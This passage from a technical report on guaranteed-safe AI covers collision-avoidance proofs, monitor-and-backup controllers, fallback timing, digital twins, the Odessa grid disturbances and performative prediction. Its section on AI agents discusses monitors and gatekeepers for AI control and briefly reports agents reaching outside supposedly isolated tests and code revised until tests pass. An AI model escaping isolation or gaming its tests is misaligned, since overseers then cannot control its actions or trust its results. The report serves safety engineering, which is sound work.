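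A bounded action space can also be too weak. In one counterexample to the looser condition, an aircraft already descending at 2,000 feet a minute receives advice to maintain its descent. The strongest descent ACAS X can later request is 2,500 feet a minute, which is too small an increase to get clear of the other aircraft, although climbing from the start would have worked. In a further 11 to 14 billion combinations, no available advisory met the looser condition. Some of these failures are unavoidable because the table includes aircraft that are already too close together.

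The comparison could miss unsafe cases because it assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and because it checked only the points stored in the table, although ACAS X also interpolates between them. Some of the counterexamples it found may also pose no danger, since the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

The model also assumes that the other aircraft holds a straight course and a constant vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed much of this restriction by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst possible moves. They still had to limit how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft. They also proved only that the pilot always has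 some manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, whereas Jeannin and colleagues proved that every way of following safe advice avoids one.

Both results depend on the pilot's cooperation. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an older warning system and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. A model in which the pilot always follows the warning system doesn't cover that accident.

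### Main controller, monitor and backup

Engineers often handle an untrusted controller with the Simplex architecture. A main controller, which may be an AI system, runs the system as long as nothing is wrong. A backup controller is simpler and performs less well, but engineers have verified it. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches between the two. For the warehouse robot, the main controller plans fast routes, the backup applies the brakes, and the monitor switches to the backup when the spare distance runs low. The safety proof covers the monitor and the backup, so engineers can replace the main controller without redoing the proof.

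The backup can also have a smaller specification than the main controller. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup only a core specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The main controller might have to obey every traffic rule and reach its destination, while the backup only has to avoid a collision.

A simple monitor checks whether the system is still in a safe state. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) builds monitors that also check whether the verified model still describes the system. It derives the conditions to check from the model and produces a proof that they are correct.

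Their example is another water tank. Suppose its capacity is 10 litres, it now contains 9.5, and the controller sets the flow at least once every two seconds. The verified model limits net inflow to the remaining capacity divided by the longest time between decisions, which is 0.5/2 = 0.25 litres per second. If the main controller requests 1 litre per second, the monitor rejects the request before any water flows.

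Now suppose the controller chooses 0.25, which the model allows, but a second later the tank contains 9.9 litres instead of 9.75. The tank has not overflowed, but the reading contradicts the model, so the proof no longer applies and the monitor starts the fallback. In practice the monitor must tolerate some error in the gauge, so the proof has to cover any leak too small to exceed that tolerance.

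The proof that the fallback is safe uses the same model that has just turned out to be wrong. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety only if there is a known limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Without that limit, the monitor can still detect departures when it takes a reading, but the fallback is not guaranteed to keep the system safe.

Run-time monitoring therefore still requires a world model, but we only have to assume that the model is never wrong by more than a stated amount. That is usually much easier to defend than assuming the model is exactly right. For example, an engineer who cannot predict how slippery a warehouse floor will be may still know that the brakes always achieve at least half their normal strength.

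A verified design can also fail if the code running on the machine differs from it. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to extend the proof from the model to executable code, and tested the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robotics hardware. While the robot runs, the monitors check the remaining assumption, which is that its physical surroundings behave as modeled.

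### Whether the fallback comes in time

Suppose the main controller or the model fails at time zero. The monitor detects the failure within a time D, and the switch to the backup takes at most a further time S, so the backup is in control by D + S. It can prevent harm only if the system is still in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. If H is the shortest time in which the failure could take the system out of those states, the condition is

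D + S < H.

The time to harm, H, ends when harm becomes unavoidable, which may be well before it happens. If a fault makes the robot 10 metres from the wall speed up from 4 metres per second by 1 metre per second each second, it hits the wall after 2 seconds, but full braking must take effect within 0.9 seconds to prevent the crash. If the monitor takes a reading every 0.5 seconds, needs 0.1 seconds to decide and waits 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take effect, the total is 0.8 seconds, which is just within the limit. With a reading every 0.7 seconds, the total is 1.0 second and the robot crashes.

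The operator can shorten D and S with better equipment or lengthen H by running the system more cautiously. At 2 metres per second instead of 4, the same robot at the same distance has an H of 2 seconds.

Slow processes make the condition much easier to meet. The factory tank with an unlisted inflow of 0.2 cubic metres a minute could overflow after 6.7 minutes. A gauge accurate to 0.1 cubic metres would show the discrepancy within about two minutes, and a worker might need another minute to stop the pump. The drain then removes at least 0.6 cubic metres a minute, which is more than the unlisted inflow adds, so the level falls. But if the drain were blocked, the unlisted inflow would keep filling the tank after the pump stopped, so engineers have to check that the backup still works in the conditions that trigger it.

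### Systems that cannot simply stop

The simplest fallback is to stop, but stopping is also an action with consequences. The table compares four systems by how long an obvious fallback remains safe.

| System | Obvious fallback | How long it remains safe |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Brake and stand still | Indefinitely, unless it blocks an exit |
| Town water tank, now at 60 cubic metres | Switch off the pump | 2 hours 40 minutes at the highest expected draw |
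| Insulin pump for type 1 diabetes | Stop the insulin | Hours, after which the lack of insulin becomes dangerous |
| Aircraft in flight | Fly straight and level | Until it meets terrain or another aircraft, or runs low on fuel |

For the water tank and the insulin pump, stopping gives people a limited time to take over. The guarantee then depends on staffing as much as control theory, because someone competent has to arrive before that time runs out. The same is true of some industrial processes, and a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

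An aircraft has no default action that is safe in every state. Even levelling off, which seems cautious, causes the near collision in the ACAS X counterexample. A backup for such a system must choose its action based on the state, so it needs its own invariant set and reliable sensors. This may make it nearly as hard to verify as the controller it replaces. Domains where the system can stop and stay stopped are much better candidates for early guarantees.

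### AI agents with software tools

A general-purpose AI agent works towards a goal by using software tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Even with only these three tools, its actions are not bounded in any useful sense. It can enter any text at the command line and run programs it has just written, and it can use email to persuade people to do things it cannot do itself.

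Whether an operator can bound the agent's actions depends more on the interface than on the agent. An agent that can only send the town's water pump a number from 0 to 20 has bounded actions, however capable it is. But if engineers also read its written advice and act on it, the agent has a second way to affect the tank that the pump's limits do not cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications about a system's outputs from specifications about outcomes, which require a world model. "No transfer above £100" is a rule about outputs, and a bank's software can enforce it by checking the amount of each transfer. But an agent could move £1 million in ten thousand transfers. A daily limit would cap each day's total, but neither limit would prevent a transfer to a fraudster.

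They also describe a much more restricted agent, which interacts only with a theorem prover and may only add to a library of formal facts. They argue that it would never get the chance to meaningfully affect the outside world. That is plausible as long as the agent has no other way out of the computer it runs on. In 2026, AI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached outside systems. An operator who claims that an agent's actions are bounded therefore has to justify trusting the isolation, including the software and settings that enforce it.

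The time condition is also hard to meet for many software actions. An agent can send a confidential file to a stranger in under a second, and no backup controller can recall it. When harm follows an action almost immediately, the check has to come before the action, because a monitor that watches for the effects would react too late. If the agent only edits files and the operator keeps earlier copies out of its reach, a monitor can work afterwards, because the operator can undo the damage. An operator could let the agent take reversible actions freely and require a gatekeeper to approve the others. The gatekeeper can easily check a request that is a number with a safe range, but if the request is an arbitrary program, it has to predict what the program will do, which may be as hard as judging the agent itself.

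## Simulators and digital twins

A gatekeeper can judge a request by trying it in a simulator first. Many industries already have simulators, which is why an existing simulator is among the five features of a suitable domain. But a simulated run that ends safely is weaker evidence than a proof, and how much weaker depends on how engineers built and checked the simulator.

### Running a model and proving something about it

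A simulator is a program that takes a starting state and a series of inputs and computes what happens next. Each run gives one possible future. A formal model describes the system in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, so a verifier can prove statements about all the futures the model allows. The balance equation for the town's water tank can be used as a simulator or as a formal model.

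Suppose the tank holds 90 cubic metres and the pump will be out of service for five hours. The town draws between 5 and 15 cubic metres an hour, and the volume must not fall below 20. A verifier finds the problem because five hours at the highest draw use 75 cubic metres and leave only 15. An engineer with a simulator has to choose particular draws. If she picks each hour's draw independently and uniformly between 5 and 15, the volume falls below 20 in only 1 run in 3,840. A thousand runs would show no failure about three times in four.

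Her failure rate also depends on the hours being independent. On a hot day people water their gardens all afternoon, so a high draw in one hour usually means a high draw in the next. If the draw were the same in all five hours, but still equally likely to take any value from 5 to 15, the failure rate would be 1 in 10. The range and the average are the same in both versions, and the proof holds in both because it needed only the range.

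Simulators can include far more detail than a verifier can handle, such as thousands of lines of code for the pump's electronics or a table of measured valve characteristics. Engineers can also use a simulator to look for mistakes in a formal model. If a simulated run contains a step that the formal model does not allow, then the model, the simulator, or both are wrong. A million runs without such a step would be encouraging, but they would not prove that the formal model allows everything the simulator or the real tank can do.

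### What clean runs can guarantee

The estimate of how long an engineer would have to watch a tank relied on the rule that N hours without an error put the error rate below about 3/N. The same rule applies to simulated runs, and it follows from a short calculation. If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. An engineer who sees n clean runs can reject, with 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies

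(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table assumes that a run takes one minute and that the engineer has a thousand processors.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 minutes |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 2 days |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 5.7 years |

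One failure in the n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developers then change the system to remove the fault, the earlier runs no longer count, because they tested a different system.

Two days of computing compares very well with three centuries beside a real tank, but the limit applies only to the simulator and to the conditions that the engineer sampled. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible events, between an event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real system. Then

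real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + δ.

If three million clean runs limit the first term to one in a million but δ is one in a thousand, the limit on the real failure rate is 0.1001%. Another billion runs could not bring it below 0.1%, because more simulation neither reduces δ nor measures it. Both require data from the real system. In the hot-day example, the simulator's physics is perfect, but the simulated failure rate is about 10 percentage points too low because the engineer sampled the draws wrongly.

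### Verification, validation and uncertainty

The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) divides the checking of a simulator into three tasks. Verification establishes whether the code correctly solves the model's equations. Validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real world, from the perspective of its intended uses. Uncertainty quantification works out how uncertain the results are and how much each source contributes. (The verifier in the guaranteed-safe framework does a different job.)

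If the temperature difference between a tank of hot water and the room halves every hour, water that starts at 80°C in a 20°C room should be at 50°C an hour later. A program that calculates the initial rate of cooling and applies it for the whole hour gives 38°C, while one that recalculates the rate every six minutes gives 49°C. Verification finds this kind of error by comparing the program's results with the equation, which doesn't require a real tank. Validation requires measuring a real tank to check whether its temperature difference does halve every hour, which it might not if, for example, the lid is off. Uncertainty quantification works out the range of possible results. If the room could be anywhere from 15°C to 25°C, the water will be between 47.5°C and 52.5°C after an hour.

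Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can carry out verification with high confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, go much further, arguing that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system.

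Oreskes and her co-authors give two reasons why models of natural systems cannot be verified. Natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always affect the result. Different models can also give the same result. Suppose a reservoir's level falls by 10 centimetres in July, as predicted by a model with a leak of 10 centimetres a month. A model with 4 centimetres of leakage and 6 of evaporation predicts the same fall. Concluding from the July reading that the first model is right would be affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring that a theory is true because something it implies was observed. In January, when little water evaporates, the two models predict different falls, and the engineer can reject at least one of them. But other models will fit both readings. Oreskes and her co-authors conclude that agreement with observations can confirm a model only partially,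 and that models of nature are mainly useful as aids to thinking.

Rykiel (1996) describes a similar dispute among ecologists. Some consider validation essential, others consider it impossible, and a third group holds that data can only show a model to be invalid.

Much of this disagreement is about the word. The National Academies' definition requires accuracy for a purpose, which is far weaker than truth and which engineers routinely achieve. A safety guarantee needs more, because an overapproximation must include everything the real system can do, and no finite set of observations can establish that it does. The argument of Oreskes and colleagues therefore applies fully to a river basin or an aquifer. It is weaker for a factory tank, because an engineer can trace every pipe, seal those that should carry nothing, and use the widths of the others to justify limits on their flow. She does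 not have to infer from the tank's past behaviour that nothing else can affect it. The system is still not perfectly closed, but she can list most of the ways something outside it could affect it.

### Why normal operation is a poor test

Engineers usually validate a simulator against existing data, nearly all of which comes from ordinary days. Suppose a utility compares its simulator with ten years of hourly records (87,600 hours), and 20 of those hours fell in severe storms. The simulator could be badly wrong in every storm and still match the records 99.98% of the time. If accidents happen mostly in storms, this figure is almost useless for judging safety.

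Random sampling inside the simulator has the same weakness. If a storm occurs in one run in a thousand, 3,000 random runs include about three storms. A controller that fails in one storm out of five would get through all three about half the time. The engineer can do much better by simulating storms on purpose. If she runs 3,000 storms without a failure, the failure rate in storms is below about one in a thousand. Since only one run in a thousand has a storm, storms then contribute at most about one in a million to the overall failure rate. She still has to cover the ordinary runs, by a proof or by many more simulations. She also needs to know how often storms really occur, and the simulator has to model them correctly.

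The last condition is the hardest, because few records exist to check it. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) lists checks in "extrapolatory conditions" among the areas that need research. These conditions lie beyond the data engineers used to build and test the model.

### The Odessa disturbances

The Texas power grid is a well-documented case. Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters convert into alternating current for the grid. Software in each inverter determines how it responds when the grid's voltage suddenly changes. On most days this software has little to respond to, so a model that leaves out some of it can look accurate for years.

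On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa and caused a short circuit. A circuit breaker cleared it within a twentieth of a second, and the voltage recovered almost immediately. But the grid lost 1,340 megawatts of generation, according to NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021). The gas plant accounted for only 192 megawatts of this. Solar plants as far as 200 miles away lost 1,112 megawatts, and wind farms lost 36. The solar and wind plants' own protection and control systems had reduced their output, although the short circuit had not disconnected any of them.

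Solar plants lost output again on 26 June, when a structure carrying a high-voltage line failed about 40 miles north of Odessa. They lost about 518 megawatts. Some 30 seconds later, equipment at one end of the line tried to reconnect it and caused another fault, and the plants lost a further 179 megawatts. Odessa had a larger disturbance in 2022. ERCOT (2022) estimated that solar generation fell by 1,709 megawatts, not counting plants that recovered within a second. Of the 14 solar sites that lost more than 10 megawatts, nine had also lost output in May 2021.

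ERCOT had simulation models of all 18 solar plants that NERC and Texas RE reviewed after the May event. Standard models, which planners use for most studies, treat the three phases of the current as one balanced quantity and advance in steps of a quarter of a cycle. Investigators had found nine causes of tripping in this event and earlier ones in California, and standard models can accurately represent only one of them. Many of the others happen too fast for these models or involve controls that they simplify away. Electromagnetic transient models are more detailed. They follow the electrical waveforms and can represent eight of the nine causes. ERCOT had detailed models of 15 of the plants.

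The detailed models should therefore have revealed the problem, but when ERCOT tested the submitted models with high voltages and sudden shifts in the waveform, the tests did not reproduce the tripping at several of the plants. The models appeared to lack the protective functions, thresholds and time limits that had operated in the field. ERCOT had not yet validated the detailed models and did not have time to compare each plant's models with its behaviour before the investigators published their report, so the evidence does not show how much each model lacked.

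The history of the models helps explain the gap. ERCOT had required detailed models since 2016 but had generally not reviewed the early ones. The stricter checks it introduced in 2020 and 2021 applied only to newly connecting plants. Some manufacturers had built protection settings into their inverters that plant owners could not see or change. Many owners did not know their plants had responded abnormally until ERCOT asked. Auditors checked whether owners had documents showing that their protection settings met the national standard, but did not check whether the plants stayed connected in practice.

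Correcting one known cause did not prevent further trips either. Two neighbouring plants tripped in May because their inverters detected a brief overvoltage. In June the same plants tripped on overcurrent and undervoltage, losing a combined 260 megawatts. The investigators thought the manufacturer had probably disabled a different protective function after the May event, and they worried that if one function was disabled, another would trip the inverters next time.

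A modeller who wanted a safety proof could have done without these details by treating the solar plants' response as nondeterministic, so that after any fault, each plant might stay connected or drop out. That model would have covered the solar losses in all of these disturbances, but it would have been expensive. Texas had 5,594 megawatts of solar output when the June event began, and a grid certified against losing all of it would need that much generation on standby, more than ten times the output lost in the first fault. Better inverter models, if they are right, are worth having because they allow a smaller reserve.

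### What regulators have required since

The losses in Texas were part of a larger pattern. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) counts more than 15,000 megawatts of unexpected losses in major events since 2016, none of which the industry's planning processes had predicted. NERC had already sent plant owners an alert about the quality of their models in June 2024. According to NERC's *Findings from Level 2 Recommendation to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, the alert's first recommendation was that every model should accurately represent the plant, as built or as expected to be built, in all expected operating conditions. RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters’ Information Not Up to Date* reports that the replies showed many owners had no current information on what their inverters could do, and that only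 7% submitted both a standard model and one specific to the manufacturer.

Binding rules have followed slowly. *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (Henry, 2026) gives the timetable. In October 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the American energy regulator, ordered NERC to write new standards. By July 2025, FERC had approved three on how these plants perform and how owners record disturbances. On 19 February 2026, it approved a package on sharing data and checking models. NERC aims to file the last group, on planning and operational studies, by 4 November 2026.

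FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) distinguishes model verification from model validation. Verification means checking that a model's structure and numbers match the documents about the plant's design and settings. This is a narrower use of the term than the National Academies', and such a check would not detect a mistake in how the code solves its equations. Validation means comparing simulation results with measurements. Planners must now compare their models of the whole system with its actual behaviour at least once every 24 months, both in steady operation and during a local disturbance. FERC had also told NERC to make owners install recording equipment so that planners would have measurements from real disturbances.

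These rules address the failures at Odessa, where a document review could have missed the inverters' hidden settings but a comparison with recorded behaviour would have exposed them. However, a comparison tests only the disturbances that occur. For example, the two plants that tripped for different reasons in May and June would have passed a June check for only the cause found in May.

### Keeping a twin up to date

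An engineer might respond to such problems by building a digital twin. The National Academies define this as a virtual representation that mimics a particular system, updates itself with data from that system, can make predictions and informs decisions. Measurements from the physical system must change the model, and the model's predictions must lead a person or a controller to change the physical system. The term emerged around 2010 at NASA, where engineers wanted a simulation to follow an individual spacecraft or aircraft through its life. A model of the third pump in the town's waterworks would be a digital twin if it took in that pump's readings every night and the operators used it to plan repairs, but a simulator of that type of pump in general would not be one, however detailed it was.

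Updating a twin makes it more accurate but complicates validation. The National Academies list many changes that may require fresh checks, including wear in the physical system, new sensors, a different data source, an altered model and a new kind of decision. The system may also reach states far from any the engineers considered when they first tested the twin. A twin may therefore need continual validation, and engineers may have to rebuild much of it after a major change to the physical system.

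For slow changes, an engineer can calculate how often to check. If a safety proof tolerates a model error of up to T, the last check established that the error was no more than E, and the error can grow by at most r a month, then

longest safe interval between checks = (T − E) / r.

Suppose the proof for the town's tank allows the pump's delivery to differ from the command by 5%, the last test put the difference at no more than 2%, and wear can add 0.5% a month. The next test is then due within six months. No such schedule protects against a sudden change. If an inverter's manufacturer installs new software the day after a two-yearly comparison, the planners may rely on a wrong model for almost two years. The remedy is a rule that nobody installs new software, replaces a part or changes a setting until the person responsible for the model knows about it and has checked the model again.

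Automatic updating can hide a fault. Suppose the tank's twin recalculates the town's usual demand every night, and a pipe begins to leak a little more each week. The twin counts the leak as growing demand. Its predictions stay accurate, so a monitor that compares them with the readings never raises an alarm. But the safety proof still assumes a draw of at most 15 cubic metres an hour, and the leak could eventually push the draw past that limit. One way to prevent this is to keep the range used in the proof fixed and let the twin adjust only within it. When the estimated draw approaches the limit, an engineer has to find out why before the AI system continues.

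The two-way connection can also create new behaviour. The National Academies warn that interactions between the parts of a twin may produce instabilities that none of the parts has alone. For example, if a controller pumps more whenever the twin predicts a shortage, and the twin treats the extra pumping as a sign of higher demand, pumping and predicted demand can keep driving each other up. A proof about the controller and a separate validation of the twin would both miss this feedback, so the world model has to include the twin's updating rule as well as the tank.

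### Models that AI systems write or learn

All this takes a lot of skilled labour, and advocates of guaranteed safe AI expect AI systems to do much of it. A language model can write a simulator as ordinary code or as a probabilistic program, which is code that makes random choices and so defines a probability for every outcome. Developers can also train a neural network on video or other recordings to predict what happens next. Many of these models work in a latent space, meaning they compress each observation into a list of numbers and predict the next list. The two approaches differ greatly in what developers can prove about the result.

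An engineer can read a simulator that a language model has written. If it contains the line V = V + u − d, she can see that it conserves water and ask where the limits on d came from. A verifier can often prove statements about all the runs of a short program, and for a small probabilistic program with a finite number of outcomes, it can calculate their probabilities exactly. For larger programs, engineers usually have to estimate probabilities by sampling, so the 3/n rule applies again. A simulator written by a language model could reach Level 3 on the framework's scale after experts have audited it in full. But every proof about the simulator still applies only to the program, and if the language model learned about the tank from last year's logs, the program would omit an overflow pipe that carried no water that year. The inverter settings missing from the Texas models were inside the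 manufacturers' products and had not been disclosed. An AI system could have written those models faster, but it would still have needed the settings.

Cheap code also makes it easy to fool oneself with tests. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 candidate simulators, and the engineer keeps one that predicts all of n test hours to within a stated tolerance. With so many candidates, a bad one may pass by luck. If K is the number of candidates, the chance that any program with an error rate of p or more passes is at most K(1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

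p ≈ ln(20K) / n,

which is about 9.9/n for 1,000 candidates, compared with 3/n for one. With 3,000 test hours, the limit on the error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.33%. That is a modest price, but the formula holds only if the language model wrote all the candidates without seeing the tests. If it revised its code after each failure until everything passed, the engineer needs new test data.

Learned models are harder to use in a proof. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (June 2026), Jie Zou, a research fellow at the University of York, accepts that these models have become very good at prediction and planning. She argues, however, that the assumptions under which they work, the limits on their uncertainty and the safety constraints often remain outside the model. For instance, a model may have learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions without representing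 what would happen if visibility deteriorated while everything else stayed the same, which an operator who plans to intervene needs to know. Zou's case is conceptual, and she does not measure how often learned models go wrong. She proposes causal models designed for safety assurance to complement the existing ones.

Video illustrates her point about missing safety constraints. A specification for the street's electricity supply might require at least 216 volts at the junction box, but a picture of the box doesn't show voltage. A tank's water level might be visible, but a second program has to read it from each predicted frame, and that program makes mistakes too. In a latent space, no number has to correspond to the volume of water.

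High measured accuracy does not remove the problem, because developers usually report averages, while a safety proof needs a limit on the largest error. Suppose a learned model of the tank has an average error of 0.1 cubic metres over 10,000 test hours. It might be off by about 0.1 cubic metres every hour, or it might be exactly right in 9,990 hours and wrong by 100 cubic metres, the whole capacity of the tank, in the other ten.

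An engineer can still use statistics to bound the error of a model that nobody understands. If the next hour is of the same kind as the 10,000 test hours, so that each of the 10,001 hours is equally likely to have the largest error, then the chance that the next error exceeds every previous one is at most 1 in 10,001. The engineer can therefore turn the model's prediction into a range by extending it in both directions by the largest error seen so far. This works for any model, including a video model, if someone can measure the error. Over a year, however, the 8,760 hourly risks could add up to an 88% chance of at least one error outside the range. The bound also no longer holds if an AI system plans with the model, because the system tends to steer towards states where the model's predictions are too optimistic, which makes the coming hours unlike the test hours.

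For now, a learned model is better suited to proposing actions than to certifying them. An AI system could use one to search through thousands of pumping schedules in a second, and a verifier could then check the chosen schedule against the one-line balance equation. If the learned model is wrong, the verifier rejects the schedule or the town gets an inefficient one, but the guarantee still depends only on the equation and its limits.

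## People who react to the system

A simulator that matches the real world may stop matching it when engineers change the AI system they are testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a hypothetical simulator that predicts one driving policy's accident rate to within one in a billion. The engineers then install a new policy which, with a probability of one in a hundred million, does something so odd that it confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not reproduce that confusion because it was modelled on drivers who had only encountered the old policy.

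### Three roles

People can play three roles in a world model, and one household can play all three. In the earlier street cable example, the voltage stays within legal limits as long as the current does not exceed 400 amps.

A household is part of a statistical load when it boils kettles and switches on lights without regard to the AI system. Its behaviour has the same probability distribution whatever rule the system follows. If the system publishes hourly prices and the household charges its car when electricity is cheap, the household is adapting, and the distribution depends on the rule. A household is exploiting the rule when it looks for whatever earns the most under the rule as written. For example, if the network company pays customers for using less than their average over the previous week, a household might run its heaters all week with the windows open and then collect money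 for turning them off.

| Role | What behaviour depends on | What past data can support |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical load | Weather, time of day, habit | A forecast, while those conditions last |
| Adapting | The same things, and what the system does | A forecast for rules similar to those already tried |
| Exploiting | The exact rule and what people can gain from it | Very little, since the most profitable moves may not be in the data |

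Adapting is often what the designer wants, since hourly prices exist to make people move their charging. It still changes the data.

### Why old data can mislead

Economists met this problem when they tried to forecast the effects of government policy. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that the numbers economists fit to past data reflect decisions people made under past policies. A new policy leads people to decide differently, so the numbers change too. Suppose households have spent 75% of every lasting rise in their income. A government that uses this figure to predict the effect of a one-time tax rebate will probably be wrong, because people tend to save more of a payment they know won't be repeated. More data from the same period would make the government more confident in the 75% figure without correcting the prediction, because the figure was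 already accurate for that period.

Lucas's critique barely applies to a statistical model of electricity demand, because people don't decide when to boil a kettle based on how an AI system adjusts a transformer. It does apply once people can see what the system does and have a reason to respond to it.

*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters, models exploitation as a game. The designer publishes a rule, and people then change what it measures if the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a lender approves anyone with £1,000 in savings. Approval is worth £30 to each applicant, who can make her account show an extra £1 for every 10p she pays in fees. She will therefore fake up to £300, so everyone with at least £700 gets a loan. The lender can respond by raising the threshold to £1,300, which is worth reaching only for people who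 really have at least £1,000. But applicants with between £1,000 and £1,300 must then pay to look richer than they are, although they qualified honestly before. The lender can make this correction only if it knows how much faking costs and how much approval is worth to applicants.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of models that affect their own data. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes z once people have reacted to that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, meaning the penalty for its errors. A model θ* is performatively stable if

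θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over all θ, when z comes from D(θ*).

In other words, a developer who deploys the model, waits for people to react, collects fresh data and retrains will get the same model back.

Suppose the network company publishes a forecast f of the evening's peak current, in amps, and car owners put off charging when the forecast is high. On a street where they react mildly, the peak is 450 − 0.5f. On a street where they react strongly, it is 750 − 1.5f. The stable forecast is 300 amps on both streets, because a forecast of 300 leads to a peak of 300. The table shows what happens if the company starts with a forecast of 320 and then uses each evening's peak as the next evening's forecast.

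| Evening | Mild reaction: forecast | Mild reaction: peak | Strong reaction: forecast | Strong reaction: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 290 | 320 | 270 |
| 2 | 290 | 305 | 270 | 345 |
| 3 | 305 | 298 | 345 | 233 |
| 4 | 298 | 301 | 233 | 401 |

The forecast settles on the first street, but on the second it swings further each evening, and on the fourth evening the current exceeds the cable's 400-amp limit.

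Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be γ-strongly convex, which means that as a function of θ it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. It must be β-smooth, so its slope changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data do. And people's reactions must be ε-sensitive, so that a change in the parameters moves the distribution of outcomes by at most ε times as much, with

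ε < γ/β.

If the loss is half the squared error of the forecast, γ and β are both 1, so ε has to be below 1. The first street has an ε of 0.5 and the second has an ε of 1.5.

The convergence guarantee no longer applies if any of the conditions fails, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can still converge for some non-convex losses under a different assumption about how the distribution responds. If reactions come in jumps, there may be no stable point, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). For example, if every car owner waits to charge whenever the forecast is above 350 amps, the peak might be 250 amps after a high forecast and 400 after a low one, so no forecast can come true.

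A stable model can still be unsafe. On a busier street where the peak is 675 − 0.5f, the stable forecast is 450 amps, and the company would predict the peak perfectly yet overload the cable every evening. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable point is the worst available model once people's reactions are taken into account. This happens when ε is above γ/(2β), and retraining converges when ε is below γ/β, so retraining reliably leads to the worst model when ε is between these two values.

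The theory is more reassuring when people react weakly, because every stable point then lies within 2Lε/γ of every best model, where L measures how quickly the loss changes with the data. But a verifier using this result would need an upper limit on ε, the strength of people's reactions, and physics doesn't supply one. A developer can estimate ε only by trying several rules and watching how people react, and people who haven't yet discovered how to exploit a rule will seem less sensitive than they are.

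### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose nondeterministic models instead, which give each person a set of possible behaviours, some of which may be probabilistic. They also allow a single system to combine strong models of its engineering with weak models of its social surroundings.

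The proof for the town's water tank would hold even if customers conspired to drain it, provided that they could not draw more than the model allows. It covers demand that varies statistically, people who adapt to the rule and people who exploit it, as long as the model includes everything they can do. A limit set by the pipe's capacity holds even for conspirators, but customers might exceed a limit taken from last year's meter readings, which record only what people did when they had no reason to act differently.

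Traffic is a good place to measure the drawback of allowing for a wide set of human behaviors, because one formula shows how much road space each assumption about other drivers requires.

### The gap between two cars

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. The simplest rule says how far a car must stay behind another in the same lane. During a response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at no more than B. With speeds v for the rear car and w for the front car, the safe gap is

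d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative.

The response time corresponds to the delay in the warehouse robot's brakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, explains that the rear car may do anything within its limits during that time, the worst being to accelerate as hard as possible.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 4 or more, and the front car brakes at no more than 8. During the response time the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

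Only the assumption about the front car changes in the table. The last column gives the number of cars that could pass per hour if each were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the safe gap.

| What the front car may do | Safe gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at up to 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 3,600 |
| Brake at up to 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| Stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,030 |
| Reverse at any speed for any distance | No gap is enough | None |

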